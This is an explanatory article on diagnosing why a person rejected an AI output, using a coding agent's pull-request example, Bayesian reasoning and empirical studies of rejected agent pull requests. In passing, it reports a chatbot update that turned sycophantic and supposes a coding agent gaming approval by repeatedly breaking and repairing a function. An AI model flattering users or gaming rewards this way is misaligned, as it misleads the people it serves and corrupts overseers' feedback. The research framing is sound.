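# Inferring Why a Human Rejected an AI Output Before Updating On It

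## What a rejection is and what can cause it

A rejection is any act by which a person declines, overrides, stops or marks down the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, with or without giving a reason. For example, a user might click a thumbs-down button, or a doctor might ignore a suggested dose. Developers collect rejections as evidence of what people want, and many systems change in response to them. An update is any lasting change of this kind. It may alter the system's weights (the numbers inside a model that determine its output), its stored memory, or its reward model (a second model that scores outputs during training).

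An update helps only if it fits the reason for the rejection. The output may have been bad, the system may have lacked a fact, the person may want something different from what other people want, or something may have kept the person from accepting the output. These reasons call for different updates, and sometimes for no update.

### An example from software

Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software with little supervision, is working on an open-source project. The project's library for reading dates is slow, so the agent opens a pull request on the code-hosting site GitHub to replace it with a faster one. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that a maintainer, someone with authority over the project, can merge or close. The maintainer closes this one without comment.

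At least four explanations are possible. The new code may mishandle leap years. The project may have to support an old runtime (the software that executes the program) that the new library doesn't work on, even if this requirement isn't documented in any of the project's files. The faster library may depend on several other packages, and the maintainer may care more about keeping dependencies few than about speed. Or the project may be in a release freeze, the period before a new version comes out when maintainers accept only urgent fixes.

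People often reject a proposal without explaining why. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), 64.1% of the rejected agent pull requests had no explanatory comment or discussion. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) excluded pull requests without human comments, then read 353 rejected ones by hand and still found no rationale for 33.1%.

### Four causes and their tests

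Each of the four explanations is an example of a general cause, and each cause has a counterfactual test, which is to ask what would have happened if one thing had been different.

Model error means that the output was worse than a competent worker would have produced from the same information. A competent programmer who swapped date libraries would try 29 February, so the leap-year bug is a model error. Holding the information fixed avoids judging the agent in hindsight, but the result depends on what counts as information the agent had. It seems fair to include whatever the agent could have looked up with its tools. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorts 600 rejected agent pull requests by reason, and in 142 of them the maintainer pointed to an existing pull request that already made the same change. A careful contributor would have searched for it first, so many of these were probably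 model errors. Peralta and colleagues instead classify duplicates under workflow causes, and count a rejection as the agent's failure only where there are signs such as failing tests or a reviewer's remark that the change did not work. Their finding that 35.7% of rejections reflected clear agent failure therefore uses a narrower definition of failure than the competent-worker test.

Missing context causes a rejection when the output was reasonable given what the model had, but wrong because of a fact it lacked. A fact counts as missing context only if knowing it would have changed the output. The old runtime counts, because a competent agent that knew about it would have kept the old library or looked for a different replacement. Most of what an agent does not know, such as the maintainer's time zone, would not have changed the output. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) has a similar category,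 "context limitation", for changes that the agent could not complete because the necessary information was in private data or in a separate repository (a project's store of code).

A rejection can come from differing values, when people who agree on the facts judge the output differently because they want different things. The test is whether another person who knows the same facts could accept the output. For example, an equally informed second maintainer who cares more about speed than about the number of dependencies would merge the change. If the second maintainer would merge it only because she has never heard of the old runtime, the two disagree about a fact, and their values may be identical.

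A human constraint is a limit of time, authority, rules, resources or noticed options that stops a person accepting an output they might otherwise accept. The test is whether the same person would accept the output if the limit were lifted. If the maintainer would merge the identical code a week after the release, the freeze was the cause. Noticed options are the limit when a maintainer would gladly have postponed the proposal but did not realise that she could do anything except merge or close it. Legal rules can also be constraints. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* describes projects that require every contributor to sign a licence agreement, which an agent cannot do, however good its code. The test for differing values is easy to confuse with this one, but it involves imagining a different person in the same situation.

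All four causes turn up in practice. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, collected 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had labelled as "AI slop", meaning low-value generated work, and recorded the reasons given for those that were still online. Maintainers objected to 64 of them as fixes that did not solve the underlying problem. Another 46 were speculative changes, which repaired faults that never occur in practice or added features nobody had discussed. In nine cases the maintainer opposed AI-written contributions on personal or ideological grounds, and 141 broke the project's policy on AI. The policy violations are hard to assign to a single cause, because a ban on AI code is a constraint on a reviewer who merely applies it but expresses the preference of the maintainer who wrote it. The sample consists of work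 that maintainers already disliked, so the counts are weak evidence of how often each cause occurs among agent proposals in general.

### Mistaken rejections and mixed causes

A fifth possibility is a mistaken rejection, where the output was right and the person would withdraw the rejection on learning that. For example, the maintainer might confuse the new library with an abandoned one that has a similar name. This resembles the case where the agent lacks a fact, except that here the maintainer lacks it.

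*The Thumbs-Down on the Right Answer* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, describes correct AI outputs that got a thumbs-down, such as a reviewer flagging a real bug in a programmer's code and a calendar agent reporting that no slot is free before Friday. Only the first is clearly a candidate for a mistaken rejection. The programmer may believe the bug is not real and would withdraw the rejection on seeing that it is, whereas the calendar user may know the answer is right and simply dislike it. Some projects allow for the possibility that they rejected work by mistake. Raskin and colleagues quote an automatic notice that invites authors to resubmit if they think a bot closed their work in error. Authors protested in 4.1% of the cases, though a protest does not show that the author was right, and many who were right may have said nothing.

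A rejection can have more than one cause. In the old runtime example, the project might support that runtime because the maintainer decided years ago to keep serving people with old machines. The rejection would then involve missing context, because the agent lacked a fact that would have changed its proposal. It would also involve differing values, because another maintainer who knew the same fact might give up those users for the sake of speed. The tests for the two causes are separate, so a rejection can meet both. Telling the agent about the runtime would prevent it from repeating the proposal but wouldn't resolve the disagreement about old machines.

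Researchers who classify real judgments also encounter cases with more than one cause. Raskin and colleagues allowed several reasons for one pull request, and Peralta and colleagues warn that they may have misclassified cases with more than one cause. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why people disagree about chatbot answers and found that a single disagreement often has several possible causes.

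### Forms of rejection

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and classified feedback along nine dimensions, among them whether a judgment concerns one output or compares several, and whether the person gives it deliberately. Rejections vary on both counts. The common forms are:

- A thumbs-down, which marks one output as bad and records nothing else.
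- A lower rank in a comparison. The person liked another output better, but both may have been good, or both poor.
- An override, in which the person lets the output stand and acts against it. The maintainer might keep the old library and tell users to put up with the delay.
- A takeover, in which the person stops the agent partway and does the rest by hand.
- An edit, which keeps part of the output and changes the remainder.
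- A complaint in ordinary words, such as "that's wrong" or a second attempt at the same request.
- Silence, where the person neither accepts nor refuses.

An edit comes after the agent has finished, so a learner can compare the original with the corrected version. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that when a person takes over during the action, one can only estimate what the agent would have gone on to do. People may also stop an agent for reasons other than disapproval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which people sometimes interrupted to supply technical context that the agent was missing.

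Complaints carry more information, though often less than one would hope. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback*, read 223 chatbot conversations and found 101 pieces of feedback, nine of them positive. Of the other 92, there were 37 in which the user repeated or rephrased the request, 24 in which they asked for a clarification that the answer should have contained, and 13 in which they said only that the model was wrong. In the remaining 18, the user said the model was wrong and gave some indication of the error or how to fix it.

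A user's silence counts as a rejection only if someone decides to treat it as one. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes a code-completion tool that logs a suggestion as not accepted if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, though the user may have been reading the suggestion or answering the phone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues instead left out cases where a user ignores an error and carries on, reasoning that these contain no feedback.

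### How human judgments train a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect preference pairs by showing people two answers to the same request and asking them to choose the better one, so each pair contains a rejected answer. They use these pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score for how good people would find it. Third, the language model, called the policy because it chooses what to output, produces new answers, and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Lambert notes that RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, which also rewards models for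 answers that a program can check.

Much of the detail in people's judgments never reaches the reward model. In one dataset that Zhang and colleagues examined, four people judged each pair and stated whether their preference was slight or significant. Standard practice reduces such votes to the majority's choice. Suppose the closed pull request became the rejected half of a preference pair, with a smaller change that the maintainer merged as the preferred half. Training would lower the score of something about the library swap, but the pair doesn't specify whether that should be the leap-year bug, the extra packages, the size of the change or the bad timing. If the reward model learns to penalize the wrong feature, the error is called reward misattribution.

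Some developers turn each reaction directly into a reward, without a model of human preferences. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit. In their simplified illustration, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing, so showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. The penalty is the same whether the code was wrong or the programmer had changed plans. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they use users' responses to produce a new version of a coding model as often as every five hours.

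Large chatbots are trained on rewards from several sources. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic (too eager to please). The company still described the clicks as often useful, since a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". That is plausible, but a thumbs-down doesn't show what went wrong or whether the problem lay with the model or the user.

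### Changing the weights or storing a note

Training changes a model's weights, which all its users share. If a model learns from one maintainer's rejection to avoid new dependencies, it will also avoid them in projects whose maintainers would have welcomed them. (A developer could keep separate versions for different customers, and the Composer team are exploring something similar.) The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and store a note that the system retrieves and reads in later sessions. Choosing between training and a note partly means choosing the correction's scope, which is the range of users, tasks and situations it should apply to.

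GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, keeps two kinds of notes. A user-level preference, such as "prefers few dependencies", applies only to the person it came from, across projects. A repository-level fact, such as "must run on the old runtime", applies to one project and is shared with all its contributors who have the memory feature. Since May 2026, the prompt asking permission to save a note has stated which kind it will be, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion scope and the Copilot CLI* (2026).

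Copilot can draw repository facts even from pull requests that maintainers closed without merging. It stores each fact with a pointer to the code that supports it, checks the fact against the current code before using it, and deletes any fact that goes unused for 28 days. These checks should catch a fact that has gone out of date. They would help less in the date-library project, where no file mentions the old runtime, so a stored fact about it would have no code to point to.

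A correction that a user meant for one account can also contribute to a change in the model's weights. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that remembered details personalise the answers in one user's account. On personal accounts, OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information to train its models if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on.

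## What a bare rejection can and cannot tell the learner

When the maintainer closes the date-library pull request without comment, the agent sees the rejection but not the reason for it. The agent can use Bayesian inference to reason about the cause. It starts with a probability for each possible cause, works out how likely a rejection would be under each one, and shifts its belief towards the causes that made the rejection likely. To do this, it needs a model of how people choose.

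### The standard choice model

Researchers in psychology, economics and AI often use the same formula for human choice. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply it to many kinds of feedback. A person has a set of options, and each option has a reward, a number for how much the person wants it. The probability that the person picks an option is

P(option) = exp(β × reward of that option) ÷ sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

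Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The person picks better options more often, but a worse option always has some chance of being picked. With only two options, the probability of picking each one depends on β times the difference between their rewards.

The number β measures how reliably the person picks what they prefer. Suppose merging a change is worth one unit more to the maintainer than closing it. If β is 0, she chooses at random and merges half the time. If β is 1, she merges 73% of the time, and if β is 5, more than 99%.

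*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that leaving β out of the formula amounts to setting it to 1. It also notes that developers can't infer β from choices unless they already know some of the rewards, because β and the rewards only appear multiplied together. A maintainer who merges 73% of one kind of change may be a careful judge with a mild preference or a careless one with a strong preference.

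Jeon and colleagues also apply the formula to acts that don't look like choices. Someone who switches off a robot could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that the person preferred stopping it to whatever it was about to do. The researchers treat a punishment as a comparison between what the robot did and what the person expected. A thumbs-down would then mean that the output fell short of an expectation, which the learner has to guess. Someone used to better answers might give a decent one a thumbs-down. The learner also has to guess which options the person had, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong inference. This would happen if the learner assumed that the maintainer could have merged during a release freeze, when the maintainer had no power to.

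### Slips and biases

A learner has to assume some value of β, and assuming one too low is usually safer than assuming one too high. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that after a person makes a poor choice, the likelihood of their true preferences falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Suppose merging is worth two units more to the maintainer than closing, but she clicks the wrong button. A learner that assumes a β of 1 gives this slip a 12% chance, so it can still believe that she likes the change. With a β of 5, the chance is about 1 in 22,000, and the learner will conclude that she dislikes it. A low β makes the learner more cautious, and it still works when the person is reliable.

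A low β allows for random slips, but people also make errors that go the same way every time. *Human irrationality* (2021) tests what happens when a learner treats such errors as random. In its simulations, using the wrong model of the person did much more damage than the person's irrationality alone. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a distant one. A learner that uses the standard formula infers that the distant reward can't be worth much more than the near one. Similarly, a maintainer who thinks only about this week's work might close a change that would save her time months from now. The learner would infer that she doesn't care about the later savings.

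Some researchers try to correct for bias by varying β from one judgment to the next. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used questions that tend to mislead people. A well-known one describes a politically active woman called Linda and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

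The training data was built to mark the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. A language model estimated how likely each preference was to reflect a bias, and the method lowered β as this estimate rose, so that suspect judgments counted for less. Models trained this way chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without the adjustment.

This is encouraging, but Horter and colleagues simulated the biased judgments instead of collecting them from people, and their questions had a known better answer, which a closed pull request usually lacks. Lowering β makes the learner trust a rejection less, but it doesn't help the learner find out whether the agent lacked a fact or the project was in a freeze.

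### The date library in numbers

The choice formula covers what a person wants and how reliably they act on it. For the other causes, writing the chance of a rejection directly is simpler. All the numbers in this example are invented, and at most one cause applies, to keep the sums short.

Before it sends the pull request, the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that its code contains an error. It gives 10% each to missing context, differing values and a human constraint, and 50% to none of these. If there is an error, the maintainer rejects the change with probability 0.8, since she sometimes misses a bug. The chance is 0.7 for missing context, 0.6 for differing values and 0.9 for a constraint. If none of the four applies, it is 0.04, which allows for slips and mistaken rejections. (In the choice formula, 0.04 corresponds to a β times reward difference of about 3.2.)

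To update on the rejection, the agent multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance of rejection. For an error this gives 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.16, and for the others 0.07, 0.06, 0.09 and 0.02. The five products add up to 0.40, the overall chance of a rejection. The agent then divides each product by 0.40 to get the new probabilities.

| Cause | Before | Chance of rejection | After the rejection | After all tests pass |
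|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | 20% | 0.8 | 40% | 13% |
| Missing context | 10% | 0.7 | 17.5% | 25% |
| Differing values | 10% | 0.6 | 15% | 22% |
| Human constraint | 10% | 0.9 | 22.5% | 33% |
| None of these | 50% | 0.04 | 5% | 7% |

The rejection makes it very likely that something was wrong, but does little to show which of the four causes was responsible. An error was twice as likely as a constraint before the rejection and is still 1.8 times as likely afterwards, because both usually lead to a rejection. An error is now the most likely single explanation, but there is a 60% chance that the cause was something else.

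Now suppose the agent runs the project's tests and they all pass, which has probability 0.2 if the code contains an error and 0.9 otherwise. The chance of an error falls to about 13%, and a constraint becomes the most likely cause at about 33%. The tests are equally likely to pass under every cause other than an error, so the agent needs evidence that is more likely under one of those causes than another to tell them apart. If it found a notice of a release freeze, which had probability 0.9 under a constraint and 0.1 otherwise, the chance of a constraint would rise to 81%.

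The starting probabilities matter too. Suppose a better agent makes errors only 5% of the time, and the chance that nothing is wrong rises to 65%. Before anyone runs a test, the chance of an error after the same silent rejection is 14%, and the chance of a constraint is 31%. A developer who assumes that most rejections are due to mistakes may therefore be wrong about a newer model, even if the assumption was correct for the previous one.

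### Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from irrationality

The agent in this example started with assumed figures for how often maintainers reject changes under each cause. Watching the maintainer for longer would not let it do without all such assumptions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that observation alone cannot separate what a person wants from how poorly they pursue it.

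They start by assuming that the learner has more information than any real system. It knows exactly how the environment works and what the person would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. They then describe the person as a reward function, which contains everything the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The learner knows the behaviour that the two produce together and has to work out the reward function, without any prior assumption about how rational the planner is.

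The first result is that any reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour, because some planner produces exactly that behaviour whatever the reward. The maintainer may dislike extra dependencies and act sensibly, or she may like them and be very bad at getting them. Without further assumptions, whatever an assistant does to serve her, there is some possible reward function for which its loss is at least half the worst loss that any assistant could cause.

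A natural reply is that the learner should prefer simpler explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. They find that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The maintainer wants nothing at all, and her planner just produces her behaviour.
- She wants exactly what she does at every moment, and always succeeds in doing it.
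- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and always fails.

This happens because any explanation that fits must generate her behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. Each absurd explanation adds only a few lines to the program for the behaviour.

Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't help the learner tell a sensible explanation from its reverse. Suppose the learner has a good account of the maintainer, in which she wants few dependencies and sometimes makes mistakes. The learner can reverse every reward, so that she wants many dependencies, and reverse the planner, so that it picks actions that go against what she wants. The two changes cancel out, so the new account predicts the same behaviour, and the program needed to describe it is about the same length.

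These results hold for programming languages that can express such reversals briefly, as ordinary languages can. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is. They argue for this informally but haven't proved it. Even if the conjecture is false, a preference and its reverse remain about equally simple.

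The learner can get around this problem by making what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting reasonably. It can't get these from observation alone. People seem to share many of them, since they constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree. The standard choice formula makes one such assumption, that people tend to pick what they prefer. This rules out the maintainer who works against her own wishes, but it is too strong because it also rules out systematic bias.

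Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give more examples of such assumptions. One is that someone red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is bad. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be far too complex to write by hand, and expect developers to add assumptions by trial and error.

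Knowing how someone reached a decision can also help show what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she would probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that she would. These opposite motives lead to the same call. Someone who could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner could tell the motives apart, provided they knew what each step in her reasoning represented.

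Asking Alice for her reason would be easier, but her answer is also behaviour that the learner has to interpret. It helps only if the learner assumes that people usually know their reasons and report them.

This result matters more for some rejections than for others. An agent can check whether its code mishandles 29 February, or whether a freeze is in force, without inferring what the maintainer wants or believes. It is harder to tell whether the maintainer has different values or rejected the code by mistake. A maintainer who doesn't care about speed may close exactly the same pull requests as one who does care but wrongly believes that the new library is slow.

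### Punishment as communication

A learner needs to make an assumption about what people are trying to do when they punish. They may intend the punishment as reinforcement, an unpleasant result that the learner will try to avoid in future, or as communication, a sign that the action was wrong. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) designed a series of experiments to find out which.

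Participants trained a virtual dog to walk along a path to a house without stepping into a garden. If a trainer praises every step towards the house, a dog that treats praise as a sign that it acted correctly will learn the route, but a dog that maximizes praise will walk back and forth along the path, because it earns more praise each time it turns towards the house again. A trainer who thought of praise as reinforcement would prevent this loop by rewarding only arrival at the house or by punishing backward steps heavily enough.

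In the first experiment, 39 people rated single moves by 24 different dogs on a scale from a mild shock to some treats. Thirty-six of the people created at least one loop that a praise-seeking dog could exploit. Ho and colleagues got almost the same result with scales that had only physical rewards and punishments, or only spoken ones. But people used praise differently. One group of 15 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, and another group of 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction.

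Three further experiments, each with 180 people, tested whether trainers stop creating loops once they see a learner exploiting them. Some learners treated the feedback as signs, and others tried to maximise praise. People successfully taught the whole route to the learners that treated feedback as signs. The praise-maximising learners stayed on the path but often failed to go into the house, but their trainers didn't reduce the praise for intermediate steps any more than the other trainers did. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual child instead of a dog.

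One experiment is less clear. Trainers gave less praise to a dog that had performed perfectly for seven days, and the total for the one loop the researchers tested was no longer distinguishable from zero. The individual steps still earned some praise.

This is good evidence that people who are trying to teach a sequence of actions use feedback mainly as communication. It applies less directly to a thumbs-down on a single chatbot answer. Ho and colleagues note that when the task is only to choose one action, both theories predict the same feedback. The participants had also been told to teach, whereas a maintainer who closes a pull request may just want it off her list.

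Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special*, an earlier theoretical paper, that learners should treat feedback as information about how valuable an action is. They give the example of Allen, whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. If Allen wrote that way only for the praise, he would stop when the mentor no longer read his work, but he would carry on if he took the praise as information about good writing.

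### What silence means

Trainers also differ in when they respond. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, asked people to train a virtual dog to chase rats that approached from twelve points. After each move, the trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The researchers classified each training session by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct moves and to more than half of the incorrect ones.

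In 125 of 227 sessions with volunteer trainers, some of whom came from dog-training forums, the trainer usually rewarded correct moves and ignored incorrect ones. In 93 sessions the trainer usually responded to both. In six the trainer mostly punished incorrect moves and ignored correct ones, and in three the trainer rarely responded to either. Paid online workers responded to both kinds of move much more often, in 446 of 519 sessions across three studies that varied the appearance of the animal or object being trained.

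Silence therefore means different things from different trainers. Loftin and colleagues describe a trainer by how often she misjudges a move, how often she stays silent when she thinks a move is correct, and how often she stays silent when she thinks it is incorrect. They estimated that the volunteers misjudged about 8.5% of the moves they responded to. Suppose a trainer with this error rate stays silent after 10% of the moves she thinks are correct and 90% of those she thinks are incorrect. She will be silent after 17% of the moves that are actually correct and 83% of those that are not, so her silence is strong evidence of a mistake. For a trainer with the opposite habits, the percentages swap and silence is equally strong evidence that the dog was right. If a trainer is silent equally often after moves she thinks are correct and moves she thinks are incorrect, her silence carries no information.

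The volunteers also trained several kinds of learner. Two learners counted each reward as +1 and each punishment as −1, then chose the move with the highest average. One ignored silence. The other counted it as zero, so a correct move's average could fall once the trainer stopped praising it. A third learner used Bayesian inference to estimate which move the trainer wanted. It learned the task perfectly in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the two that used averages.

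The Bayesian learner assumed that silence was uninformative, so this gap doesn't come from interpreting silence better. The Bayesian learner also counted only the trainer's last response to each move, which let people correct a slip, while the others added up all the responses.

*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) tested silence more directly. It compared the same Bayesian learner with a version that also inferred each trainer's habits from moves for which it already knew the right answer. The version that inferred habits learned the task perfectly in 50% of sessions, and the other in 23%. Nearly all the trainers had experience with dogs, and most ignored incorrect moves, so there was a lot to gain from interpreting silence. A learner that assumes the wrong habits can do much worse than one that ignores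 silence. This is a risk for the code-completion tool that records a suggestion as not accepted after ten seconds, because it applies the same rule to every user.

### Treating every "no" as a number

Sometimes a system needs only a fixed penalty for each rejection. For example, if programmers reject most suggestions of a certain kind from a tool that suggests their next edit, the tool can show fewer of them without knowing why, because an unwanted suggestion is a nuisance whatever the reason.

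The penalty is a poor guide to what should change. In the date-library example, a learner that subtracts one point per rejection subtracts the same amount before and after the tests pass, even though the chance of an error falls from 40% to 13% once they pass. If the cause was a release freeze, the agent learns to avoid a library swap that the maintainer would have merged a week later.

Collecting more rejections helps with mistakes that are equally common for all kinds of change, which tend to average out, but not with causes that affect some kinds more than others. For example, during a freeze, maintainers merge small urgent fixes and close large changes. A learner that records only the outcomes will find that large changes fail more often, and it may then avoid them even when there is no freeze. More data from the same projects would make it more confident in this mistake.

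A further problem arises if the learner tries to maximise total approval. A coding agent that earns a point for every approved step could score more by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same function than by finishing the job, like the dog that walks back and forth for praise. People who approve a step to mean "this step was right" may not notice that they are rewarding the repetition.

A learner can avoid some of these errors by keeping the rejection together with the facts around it, such as the test results, the date and the maintainer's habits. It can then estimate the probability of each cause and revise the estimates as evidence comes in. Someone has to supply the starting probabilities, and bad ones can mislead the learner as badly as a fixed penalty. But this approach lets the learner wait when the cause is unclear. After the tests pass, for example, the probability of a constraint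 is 33% and that of missing context is 25%. No single change to the model is likely to be right, so it may be better to look for a freeze notice or ask the maintainer before making any.

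## Model error: establishing that the output was at fault

In the date-library example, the agent started from an invented 20% chance that its code contained an error. Several teams have estimated how often errors explain real rejections, mostly by reading unmerged pull requests written by AI agents, and their estimates range from about 1% to 39%. This is difficult partly because they have to determine both whether the code was faulty and why the maintainer closed the pull request. A maintainer may reject code that works, or reject faulty code for some other reason.

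### How often agents' errors explain rejections

Peralta and colleagues took closed pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars (a rough measure of popularity on GitHub). Of these, 9,799 had human comments, including 3,620 rejected ones. The 353 rejections they read by hand fell into three groups:

- Agent failure (126 cases, or 35.7%). Failed checks or a reviewer's remark pointed to a fault.
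- Workflow reasons (110 cases, or 31.2%). The pull request duplicated other work, another change had replaced it, it had gone inactive, it was only a trial, or the agent had submitted it in the wrong place.
- Unknown (117 cases, or 33.1%). Neither the comments, the test results nor the circumstances of the closure gave a reliable sign of the reason.

Two people classified each pull request independently and put ambiguous cases in the unknown group. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.90, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. This shows that different readers apply the rules consistently, but the rules can still miss the true cause. A pull request with a failing test would normally count as an agent failure even if the maintainer closed it because of a release freeze and never looked at the tests.

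It's unclear whether most of the rejected pull requests in Peralta and colleagues' sample were bad. They conclude that agent failures were not the main cause of rejections, but agent failures make up 53% of the 236 cases with a visible reason. The share in the whole sample would be 36% if none of the unknown cases were agent failures and 69% if all of them were.

The shares also differ between agents. For Devin, 24.2% of 153 rejections were agent failures and 45.1% had workflow reasons. For OpenAI's Codex, 47.8% of 113 rejections were agent failures and 16.8% had workflow reasons. Much of this contrast probably arises because Devin can automatically close its own pull requests when nobody responds, with messages such as "Closing due to inactivity for more than 7 days." In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, inactivity accounts for 32.1% of Devin's rejections and 0.9% of Codex's. These closures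 add to Devin's rejections without adding errors, which lowers its share of agent failures. Codex's higher share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it wrote worse code.

It helps to count errors among all closed pull requests instead of only the rejected ones. In the data of Peralta and colleagues, 46% of Devin's closed pull requests were rejections, compared with 29% of Codex's. Multiplying by the shares above gives a clear agent failure in about 11% of Devin's closed pull requests and 14% of Codex's. If all the unknown cases were failures too, the figures would be 25% and 24%. A developer who treated every rejection as an error would think Devin was much worse than Codex, while the evidence of actual errors hardly separates them. (The two agents also worked on different tasks in different projects, so this isn't a fair contest between them.)

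### Why the studies disagree

Other teams sorted rejections from the same dataset, AIDev, so their studies don't draw on independent data. AIDev covers five agents (Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code). Almost all of its pull requests date from January to July 2025, so the studies describe agents that are now more than a year old. If newer agents make fewer errors, errors may explain a smaller share of their rejections.

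*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* covers 600 rejected pull requests, 38 of which were no longer accessible. The largest group, 228 (38%), closed without meaningful human involvement ("reviewer abandonment"). Another 188 (31%) were unsuitable as requests, mostly because they duplicated existing ones. Faulty code accounts for 133 (22%), including 99 that failed automatic builds or tests. In the remaining 13 (2%), the agent didn't follow the reviewers' instructions or couldn't meet a licensing requirement.

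We can infer little about the code from the fact that a pull request was abandoned. If a bot closes a pull request that nobody has looked at, nobody has rejected the code.

Two studies of rejected bug fixes reached very different results, although bug fixes ought to be easier to classify because a fix either works or doesn't. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, examined 326 rejected fixes. They attributed 22.1% to another pull request having solved the problem, 18.1% to failing tests and 15.3% to incorrect or incomplete fixes, and left only 4.0% unexplained. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, examined 306 and found no clear reason for 49.3%. They attributed 17.3% to inactivity, 6.9% to failed automatic checks and 5.6% to incorrect fixes.

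*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined 219 rejected pull requests. Of these, 38.8% had no feedback, another 12.3% were inactive, and 10.5% introduced bugs or broke compatibility with other software.

| Study | Rejections by agents examined | Faulty code or failed checks | No visible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 36% | 33% |
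| *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* | 600 | 22% | 38% (abandoned) |
| *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* | 545 | 1% | 69% |
| Alam and colleagues | 326 fixes | 39% | 4% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 fixes | 13% | 49% |
| Rabbi and colleagues | 219 security changes | 15% | 39% |

The error shares for the last three studies combine several of the researchers' own categories, so they are only roughly comparable.

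One reason for the spread is how much evidence the researchers read. For *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, they took the reason from the review discussion. If a test failed and the maintainer closed the pull request without a word, the case would count as unknown. They found no feedback for 82.6% of Codex's rejections. Alam and colleagues also looked at the code changes and commit history, and attributed about 55% of Codex's rejected fixes to failing tests. (The counts for each agent in their table don't add up exactly, so this figure is approximate.)

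The share of test failures also depends on which agents a study includes. Abujadallah and colleagues left out Codex because they couldn't reliably identify its contributions. Codex produced 50 of the 59 test failures that Alam and colleagues found, and excluding it lowers their share of test failures from 18% to about 4%.

Leaving out Codex can't explain the gap between 4% and 49% in the share of cases without a reason, because none of Alam and colleagues' unexplained closures came from Codex. They traced linked issues to check whether another pull request had already fixed the bug, which probably recovered some reasons missing from the discussion. They also used categories such as "no review conducted" for cases that another team might have called unexplained. The cases were hard to judge, too. Abujadallah and colleagues' raters agreed with a kappa of only 0.605, and a third author had to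 settle 93 disagreements.

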